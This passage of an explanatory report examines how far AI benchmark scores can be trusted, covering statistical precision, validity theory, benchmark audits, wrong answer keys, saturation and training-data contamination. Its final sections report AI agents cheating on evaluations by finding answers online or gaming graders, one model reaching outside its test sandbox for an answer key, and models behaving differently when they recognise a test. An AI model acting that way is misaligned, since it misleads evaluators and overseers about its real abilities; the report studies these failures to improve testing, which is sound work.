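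NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose a rival chatbot is good at arithmetic but overcautious, and refers many simple questions to a caseworker, which the county marks as wrong. It gets 60% of the income-limit questions and 90% of the changing-income questions right, or 0.75 overall against the first chatbot's 0.70. With ten trials per question, the standard error of the difference on these 100 questions is 0.017, so the rival's lead of 0.05 is about three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. For the wider population of questions, the standard error is 0.048, so the same lead is only about one standard error. It is larger because the rival scores 0.4 lower on each easy question and 0.5 higher on each hard one, which makes the result depend on the mix of questions drawn. If the sample had included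 56 easy questions instead of 50, the first chatbot would have been ahead.

Averages can also hide how a system fails. The tested models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question. By Miller's formula, a tester with money for more answers should spend relatively more of it on new questions for the table task and on repeated attempts at the same questions for the logic task.

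Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, but the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned hardly predicted which questions would be hard for them. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, using human difficulty labels to balance a test does not necessarily balance its difficulty for models.

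The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The county's example would violate them, because a question that the chatbot always solves has infinite log-odds, and no bell curve fits two separate clumps of questions. The simple version also assumes that the same items are hard for every system, which is not true of the overcautious rival. NIST therefore limits its claim to models that are "well specified", and notes that the method offers some ways to check this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's own Bayesian tool for the same kind of analysis, which is designed to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

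### From a score to an ability

So far, the wider population has meant questions like those in the test. People who buy or regulate AI systems usually want to know about something less definite, such as whether a chatbot can reason about benefits. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence and anxiety, which have no agreed list of items to sample from.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four ways to validate a test. Testers can compare its scores with an outcome measured later (predictive validity) or at about the same time (concurrent validity). They can also define a universe of items and sample it systematically (content validity), which is the same idea as generalised accuracy. They need construct validity when no available outcome or universe of items fully defines the quality they want to measure.

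Their account of construct validity requires a theory that could turn out to be wrong. The tester has to say how the construct relates to other things, some of them observable, in what they called a nomological network. Someone who claims that a benchmark measures reasoning about benefits might predict that high-scoring chatbots will apply an unfamiliar state's rules correctly if the prompt explains them, and that scores won't change if the families in the questions are renamed. If renaming them halves the scores, that is evidence against the claim. They wrote bluntly about test makers who explain such results away: "Rationalization is not construct validation."

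One of the paper's examples applies almost directly to language models. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score rises, its validity is poor. Training on benchmark-style questions is a form of coaching, so a developer who reports a rising score should be able to show improvement on tasks unlike the training questions. The paper also recommends watching people take the test, much as evaluators read a model's transcripts, because a mathematics test partly measures reading if most errors come from misreading the questions.

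Psychologists later stopped treating these as separate kinds of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a score, not of the test itself. On this view, no benchmark is simply "validated", because it may support the claim that a chatbot knows the income limits but not the claim that it can advise a family.

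Messick named two main ways that interpreting a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure, as when a test of benefits advice contains no incomplete questions. In construct-irrelevant variance, something the test isn't supposed to measure affects the scores. Heavy reading demands in a test of factual knowledge can lower scores, as can answers that a scoring program can't parse. Clues in the format or familiar material can raise them, and contamination is an extreme case of this.

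Messick also counted social consequences as evidence, but a harmful result counts against the validity of a test's use only if the harm comes from one of the two faults. For example, if Spanish-speaking applicants get bad advice because the test contained no Spanish, the county has a measurement problem as well as a policy problem.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this tradition into conditions for machine learning. Each step away from the test needs its own:

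| Inference | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Score on the test items | Expected score on new items of the same sort | The items are independent of the system, come independently from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | Expected score on one benchmark | Expected score on related benchmarks | Performance holds across related problems and data, and scores are informative about other measures |
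| Conceptualisation | Expected scores on benchmarks | Performance on the task in general | The benchmark problem describes the task, the data represent its main classes, and the scoring reflects success |
| Decision | Performance on the task | A rule for acting on it | The rule reflects what people want, treats groups fairly and has no bad side effects on the wider system |

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and weaker ones may be enough for a modest claim. The paper also describes a separate inference for claims that no system could do better.

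Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which computer vision systems name the object in a photograph. It does fairly well on conceptualisation, since its classes cover a wide range of ordinary things. The scoring is weaker, because each photograph has one official label, although about a fifth of them could plausibly have more than one. A system also gets full marks if the official label is among its five guesses, so it can name a dog's breed correctly and still get full marks when its other guesses are unrelated, such as "shovel" and "fan". The benchmark was still useful, but a low error rate on it doesn't quite mean that a system is good at recognising what is in a picture.

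More recent work applies validity theory to agents, and benchmark auditors use it too. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that judge models can agree perfectly about conversations with a simulated user who behaves like no real applicant. Their agreement shows only that they saw the same distorted conversation. Caban also proposes multiplying the validity that survives each stage of a test, so that stages that preserve 70%, 80% and 75% leave 42% overall. Caban presents this as a heuristic and could not estimate a value for the judging stage in any of the five test set-ups studied, so the calculation is best read as a reminder that faults accumulate.

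### Carrying a result to another setting

The county's chatbot scored 0.70 on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Suppose the neighbouring state's records show that 80% of its applicants' questions involve a change in income. Its agency can reweight the result, by multiplying the success rate for each kind of question by that kind's share of the local work and adding up:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

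The calculation needs the right local shares and a test that covers every kind of case that occurs. Its main assumption is that the success rate within each kind of case stays the same in the new setting. If so, the original mix of questions doesn't matter, and a vendor gains nothing by filling a test with easy ones. The estimate is less precise, however, because it now relies mostly on the fifty hard questions. With one trial per question, its standard error rises from 0.035 to 0.055, even if the shares are exactly right.

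The assumption can fail because the circumstances differ. Applicants in the neighbouring state may write from a phone, in Spanish, and forget to say when the new job started. If the chatbot then solves only 25% of the changing-income cases, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. The agency would still calculate 0.52, because it used the county's 40% accuracy on those cases.

It can also fail if the categories are too coarse, even when the chatbot behaves identically in both places. Suppose half of the county's changing-income questions are about wages, where the chatbot succeeds 70% of the time, and half are about self-employment, where it succeeds 10% of the time. The average is 0.4, as before. If 80% of such cases in the neighbouring state involve self-employment, the rate there is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, and overall accuracy falls to about 0.38. Splitting the category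 would fix this, but each split leaves fewer questions to estimate each rate. If the county divided its fifty hard questions into ten groups of five, the typical standard error for a group would be about 0.2, making the estimates nearly useless.

ImageNet shows that the problem arises even when people try hard to keep the setting the same. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, researchers built a new version of the benchmark by imitating the original method of collecting photographs. Established systems did about 11% to 14% worse on it. The researchers blamed subtle differences in how they had collected the data. They did not blame developers for gradually fitting their systems to the old test photographs, because the gap was smaller for newer systems, which had had more time for that. Reweighting by type of object would probably not have predicted the drop, because the new photographs seem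 to have been harder in ways that no label recorded.

Reweighting is still worth doing, since it takes little effort and corrects for a known difference. But the county's test data cannot show whether the success rates hold at the neighbouring agency. That agency has to try the chatbot on some of its own cases, much as a hospital validates a diagnostic model on its own patients. Fifty local cases involving changing income would give a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a large drop in the success rate but not a modest one.

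### If the test only has to rank systems

A practical evaluator may reply that much of this is irrelevant. The county has to choose between products, so it needs to know which is better, but it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.70 or 0.52.

Rankings of systems can be more reliable than their individual scores. Systems scored lower on the recreated ImageNet but stayed in the same order, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite several other image collections with the same pattern. Comparisons can also be much more precise than single scores, because when two systems answer the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set affects both. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the tester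 compares only their overall scores from one run. If the tester compares them question by question and averages repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang found that models' inconsistent answers to the same question usually add more noise to these comparisons than the choice of questions does, so repeated trials help more with ranking two similar models than with estimating one score.

Ranking systems still requires an assumption about how they differ. A question that is equally hard for every system lowers all the scores without changing their order. But if systems are better at different things, the order can change with the mix of questions. The overcautious rival beats the first chatbot on the county's test, and by much more in the neighbouring state (0.84 to 0.52 after reweighting). In an office where 80% of questions are about published income limits, the first chatbot scores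 higher, by 0.88 to 0.66. Asking more test questions would not produce a ranking of the two that is correct for every office.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this matters for agents. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Their main data came from 29,923 attempts at tasks in nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, with many combinations missing. They fitted mixed models with added terms for scaffolds and for the way particular models suit particular tasks or scaffolds. From these they calculated a generalisability coefficient, G, for ranking models on a benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds:

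G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s))

Each V is a variance. V(model) comes from lasting differences between models, and the terms after it come from chance or from advantages that depend on the task or scaffold. A value near 1 means another test of the same design would probably rank the models in much the same order.

On the nine benchmarks, a corresponding coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A county buying a finished chatbot can therefore place some trust in this kind of ranking. It should be much more careful if it wants to pick a language model and build its own software around it, because the top model's rank may be due to the scaffold.

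Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10, because adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t, the number of tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the coefficient would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding variety helped more. For a ranking across different kinds of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. The researchers estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 for some $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections come from the fitted model and assume that any new benchmark would be about as informative as those already in the set.

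Judge models cause the same problem. If a judge favours one system's style, it will do so on every item, so adding items does not reduce the bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows with the same algebra that only adding judges can average it out. Safety rankings may be fragile too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the tendency of particular models to do well on particular benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variation in safety scores. The analysis covered five models and four benchmarks, and the intervals around its estimates of how well the ranking would generalise extended to zero. That is too little data to show that safety rankings don't transfer, but it gives no grounds for assuming that they do.

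A ranking also doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores generalised substantially less well than rankings on every benchmark, which matters to anyone who sets a minimum score for a purchase or a safety threshold. Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case is a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how American teenagers' lives would turn out. For school grades, resampling the test data changed the winner more than half the time. The best model scored 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

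## Audits of existing benchmarks

Measurement theory sets conditions that a benchmark should meet before anyone treats its score as evidence of an ability. Several research groups have checked how far published benchmarks meet these conditions. Some read the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and others ran dozens of models on them and compared the scores.

### What benchmark makers report about their own tests

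*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that specialists define the term in many ways or in no clear way, as with "harmlessness". Including the papers that gave no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measure. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience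 samples (items that were easy to get) and another 27.0% did so in part, a total of 39.3%, but a later passage gives the total as 27.0%.

Some of these faults are easier to repair than others. If the makers of a benchmark left out error bars, a later user with the results for each item can calculate them, as NIST did for GPQA-Diamond, but reanalysing the results does not fix a poor sample of questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators and therefore uses easy numbers. A high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with awkward numbers. The county would make a similar mistake if it built its benefits test from old training exams for caseworkers, which assume that somebody has already collected the facts.

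The percentages are rough. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre summarised about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, vague definitions of what is being measured, commercial pressure, gaming, and using benchmarks because others do. In one case they describe, a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately had mostly learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it would have been least useful for patients who had not yet been treated.

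Because the team picked papers for being critical, the review can't show how common each fault is. Its conclusion is aimed at regulators, since the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in judging whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust. Eriksson and colleagues think benchmarks are not yet fit to be the only or main source of that assurance. They would rather have a standard way to decide which benchmarks deserve trust than a standard set of benchmarks. (These are their own views, not the Commission's.)

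Branford and Kraft (2026) go further in *The Benchmark Trap*, citing the review of 445 benchmarks to argue that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That conclusion doesn't follow from the review, in which 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of validity. Some of the other 46.6% may present good tests without explaining why they are good. Finding out requires running models on the benchmarks and examining the scores.

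### Whether tests with the same label agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared model rankings using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, a model that ranks high on one should rank high on the other, and the two rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble the ranking from a test of something else. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, which gave four abilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests.

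The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four no longer separated the models well, and on the other four, scores depended on how a model formatted its answers. For bAbI, one of these last four, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route. On those 52, 47 of the models scored zero.

They calculated rank correlations for the remaining 48 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed. Correlations were fairly high among ability tests with the same label. Among safety tests with the same label, the average correlation was 0.29 lower, and for bias, refusal and safety detection (spotting unsafe text), the correlations for many pairs were near zero or below. If a vendor reports a good result on one refusal benchmark, the county can't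 assume that the chatbot would do well on another.

For the 37 benchmarks where it was possible, they also analysed individual answers. They used a simple item response model based on ability and difficulty, like NIST's mixed model. They fitted it twice for each pair of benchmarks, first with one ability per AI model across both tests and then with a separate ability for each test. Each time they held back a fifth of the answers and tested how well the fitted model predicted them. If two tests measure the same thing, separate abilities shouldn't improve the predictions much. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the fitted model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

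| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

By this measure, reasoning tests have as much in common with knowledge tests as with each other. The rank correlations show the same pattern. With summarisation excluded, ability tests with different labels correlate as strongly as those with the same label.

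The method does distinguish refusal from over-refusal, as it should. Over-refusal tests check whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests, and models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on these tests (average correlation −0.42). So the failure to separate reasoning from knowledge probably isn't just because the method is insensitive.

The scoring format also affects which benchmarks' scores correlate. Desai and colleagues ran a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to predict the correlation between each pair. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format (multiple choice, free text matched to a key, or free text marked by a judge model) and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped formats only by whether a judge model did the marking, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

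These figures may overstate the effect of format. In this group, judge models marked only refusal tests, so any two tests marked by a judge model also share a concept. In the second regression, reasoning and comprehension tests count as sharing a format, but they would probably correlate strongly even if their formats differed.

The evidence from bias tests is clearer. Several of these tests give separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two different tests should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same test. Instead, the correlations within a test were higher, by 0.72 on average.

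### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a common test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. It can choose John, Maria or "not answerable", and the correct answer is "not answerable" because the passage doesn't say. A model with a stereotype about men may answer John, but a model that merely reasons badly may do so too, and both mistakes count the same in BBQ's accuracy score.

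Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. If accuracy rises from one model to the next, the new model may reason better without being any less biased.

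DecodingTrust-Fair, another test with the bias label, has models predict from a list of personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and marks them down if their answers differ by race or gender. A model whose answers reflect actual inequality more accurately may therefore score worse. Refusals can similarly distort a test of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so its score does not show that it lacks that knowledge.

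The researchers caution that a weak correlation between two tests of the same safety concept does not necessarily mean that either test is bad. The concept may have several parts, and a model that is good at one need not be good at the others. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies and which combines five indicators that need not correlate with one another. Two bias tests may likewise disagree because they measure different parts of bias. Even so, a buyer who sees only the word "bias" on a report can't tell which part the test covered.

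The researchers also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise scores on every ability test and so make reasoning and knowledge look alike. However, eight of the nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so old models don't explain the pattern.

### Predicting one score from others

An official choosing a chatbot may not care what a benchmark score measures if it predicts something useful. Two studies from August 2026 tested whether benchmark scores do so.

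Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that need tools. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard in July 2026, when 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular setting) had scores on all four benchmarks and on eight others, which mostly test academic knowledge and technical skill.

The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Under the rule set in advance, the data supported a single factor, with no separate factor for economic work. The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%.

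The structural test suggests one ability, while the predictive test suggests more than one. Zhu attributes this partly to the tests' different thresholds. In the structural test, a second factor had to be stronger than random data of the same size would produce, which is hard with only 96 configurations, whereas the predictive test required only a small but consistent gain. The gain was not specific to economic benchmarks, since three factors also predicted the other benchmarks better than the plain average did. It also depended on the prediction method. With tree-based methods, which fitted the data worse than linear ones, the plain average predicted better than the three factors.

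Commonsense benchmarks did less well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models on four of them, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They also tested the models on eight other tasks that call for common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. The benchmarks consistently predicted performance well on only two of the eight tasks: keeping track of what a character wrongly believes, and following physical changes through a story. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places out of 23.

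Here too, two methods gave conflicting results. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and scores on tests of other kinds, they found no reliable correlation between any benchmark and any task. But when they predicted results for a model family they had left out, adding the commonsense scores improved the predictions considerably for the same two tasks. With 23 models, the adjusted correlations may have been too imprecise to reveal a real effect.

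They also tested repaired versions of the four benchmarks, two with reworded questions and two with the bad items removed. The repairs did not improve the predictions, and in one case made them much worse. Scores on the original WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for the reworded version, which the two researchers had helped to write. This is thin evidence about current products, since the models were fairly old and one of the tasks had only 31 items, but it suggests that fixing a benchmark's flaws does not necessarily make it more useful.

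### The case for benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can draw support from these results, because models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on the rest. Every pair of benchmarks in Zhu's data was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which the paper cites, found an average of 0.73 across 591 models. If a general ability underlies all these scores, an average over many benchmarks would measure it quite well, even though reasoning tests resemble knowledge tests and any one benchmark may have faults. A simple average also predicted most of the differences between models on an economic benchmark that was not included in it. Such an average is easy to calculate and useful to a county that wants a shortlist of capable models.

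The forecast is less impressive for models of the same age, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Information about timing and scale explained 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks without any test scores. A county choosing between two models from the same month can rely only on the part of the forecast that doesn't depend on release date.

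The county also needs to know more than a chatbot's general ability. Safety tests agree with one another much less than tests of general ability do, so a high average score is poor evidence that a chatbot will protect applicants' data or treat them equally. Both August studies predicted only other test scores and did not measure what happens when people work with the models, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring chatbot produces more correct applications for benefits.

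### Wrong answer keys

All these comparisons depend on the answer keys being mostly right. In recent audits, the share of suspect items ranged from less than 1% on one benchmark to more than a quarter on another.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, says the developers removed 3,634 of 69,168 benchmark items (5.3%). The share removed was 0.6% on a test of cultural knowledge and 18.2% on a medical test. Translated benchmarks are particularly at risk, because translation can change which answer is correct. A benefits test translated from English into Spanish could have this problem.

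MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, had worse audit results. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used an AI auditor to check each of 1,047 items five times. The auditor found the answer key suspicious at least four times for 279 items (26.6%). Physicians had reviewed seven cases by then and agreed with the auditor on all of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If physicians agreed with only 65% of such findings, they would still agree with all seven about one time in 20.

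Wrong answer keys can make a test look harder than it is. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. Eight leading models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had contained errors.

Rankings may change much less. *From Small to Large* (2026) used AI to audit 612 medical questions, most of which either divided the four leading models or were ones that all twelve models in the study had answered wrongly. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answer key, checked every objection and upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the order unchanged, except that two previously tied models from the same developer ended up 0.3 points apart.

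Most of these auditors were AI models, which may share a misconception with the tested models and so wrongly change a correct answer key. They also mainly checked items that models had failed or disagreed on. The *Jais 3* developers acknowledge that their method misses a faulty item if every screening model gives the answer in its key. Such audits are therefore better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

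Errors also spread when benchmark makers copy items from older datasets without checking the labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks to pick out suspicious items, and 95% of the top 200 were faulty. The paper traced some of the faults to such copying. One reward model (a model that developers use to grade answers during training) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, a gap that contamination could explain.

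Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are high. Suppose that the key is wrong for 25 of the 500 benefits questions and that the chatbot answered all 25 correctly. Its official score is 455, but it got 480 right, so more than half of its 45 apparent mistakes were mistakes in the key. A perfect chatbot would score 475, or 95%. Any chatbot that scored higher must have given some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised them. Even a correct key goes out of date if the legislature changes the income limits.

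### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each one they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap. They called the result R and calculated:

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were at least highly saturated (0.7 or more), including 14 that were very highly saturated (0.9 or more).

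The "nearly half" count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Suppose the best and fifth-best chatbots score 93% and 91% on the 500 benefits questions. With the square root, the test counts as having about 22 questions and its saturation is 0.94, which is very high. With all 500 questions, its saturation is 0.26, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of items on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although most of the others moved just one category and the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, but the study is a fair guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others.

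About 55% of the benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error.

Saturation isn't always a fault. If the questions about income limits are sound and every leading chatbot gets nearly all of them right, the chatbots have probably mastered the topic, and the county can choose between them on other grounds. But scores can also level off because the test is defective. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

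The choice of models also affects whether a benchmark appears saturated. Desai and colleagues found only four of their 56 benchmarks saturated, but their models ranged from very small to very large, and they compared the best model with the middle one rather than the models ranked just below it. A benchmark that can't help choose between two leading models may still help a county decide whether a small, cheap model running on its own computers would be good enough.

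## Tests on hidden data, and what distorts a score

A benchmark can have sound questions and a correct answer key and still give a misleading score. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the developer may have tried several versions and published only the best result. An agent may have looked up the answers, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. NIST has started a programme of tests on hidden data. Hiding the data protects well against memorised questions, but much less, if at all, against the other distortions.

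### Test questions in the training data

The clearest evidence on contamination comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on test data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but about 100 copies pushed them close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models, which solved almost none of the problems.

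So a high score can come entirely from memory. But the largest of these models had only 344 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a commercial model has, so the experiment can't show how much memory adds to the score of a model that is also good at mathematics. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) used a model with 7 billion parameters and some real ability. After further training on 15,000 clean examples, it averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. When the training examples included three copies of those benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so including the benchmarks raised the average by more than half as much as using eighty times as much clean data did.

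Developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in what a model writes. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to reproduce other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, and copied a spelling mistake. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

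When Qin and colleagues counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The adjusted average is not an estimate of ability, because the method errs in both directions. It gives ERNIE only 3.7% on HumanEval, although the model could presumably solve some of the problems it had memorised. It also misses cases in which a model may remember an answer but be unable to recite the question. ERNIE's lead is therefore not evidence that it is the best of the four, but its proper rank is unknown.

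The researchers found similar signs in a finished agent model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a piece of four-part harmony, and its instructions do not mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the scoring program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated scoring rules it had not been shown on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Some of these may be good guesses (music textbooks give standard vocal ranges), and an AI judge did the counting. When familiar programming tasks were given slightly different requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate on 89 tasks fell from 84% to 68%, though the altered tasks may also have been harder.

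### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, much like a chess player's. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers reported that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. On the usual chess scale, that would make a model appear likely to win about 64% of the votes against an equally good opponent. The researchers then entered several private versions on the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even if its versions were identical.

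The gain comes from luck. Suppose the vendor of the benefits chatbot has ten equally good versions, each with an independent 91% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of each score is 1.3 percentage points, and the best of ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The vendor could expect to advertise 93% for a version no better than the other nine. The vendor could remove this bias by testing the winning version once more and publishing only the new score.

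### Agents that get round the task

An agent with tools has more ways to get a score it doesn't deserve. Staff at NIST's testing centre used an AI tool to search the centre's test records for cheating, and checked the successful cases by hand. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, for example on the internet. This can happen even if the model's training data contained nothing from the test. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

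On two public benchmarks, Cybench (cybersecurity) and SWE-bench Verified (programming), successful cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 0.3% of records, depending on the type of cheating. On the centre's own version of CVE-Bench, also a cybersecurity test, the figure was at least 4.8%. That test had only 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of them, so the figure probably reflects those tasks more than agents in general. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, as CAISI also found.

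These figures come from 2025 and may be higher now, because the only models that had succeeded in cheating on Cybench were two of the newer and more capable ones. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes a case from this summer in which a model fetched the answer key from the internet instead of solving the task.

### Models that recognise a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research finding that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. Their measured accuracy may depend on the prompts and records that researchers choose, a problem that *EvalDetectBench* (2026) sets out to correct. If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, the test measures how the model acts when someone is checking.

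*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note telling the models they were being evaluated. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. This is good evidence that a test can make a model look less biased than it is. But it does not show how often models work out for themselves that they are being tested, and without the note most showed little or no sign of having done so.

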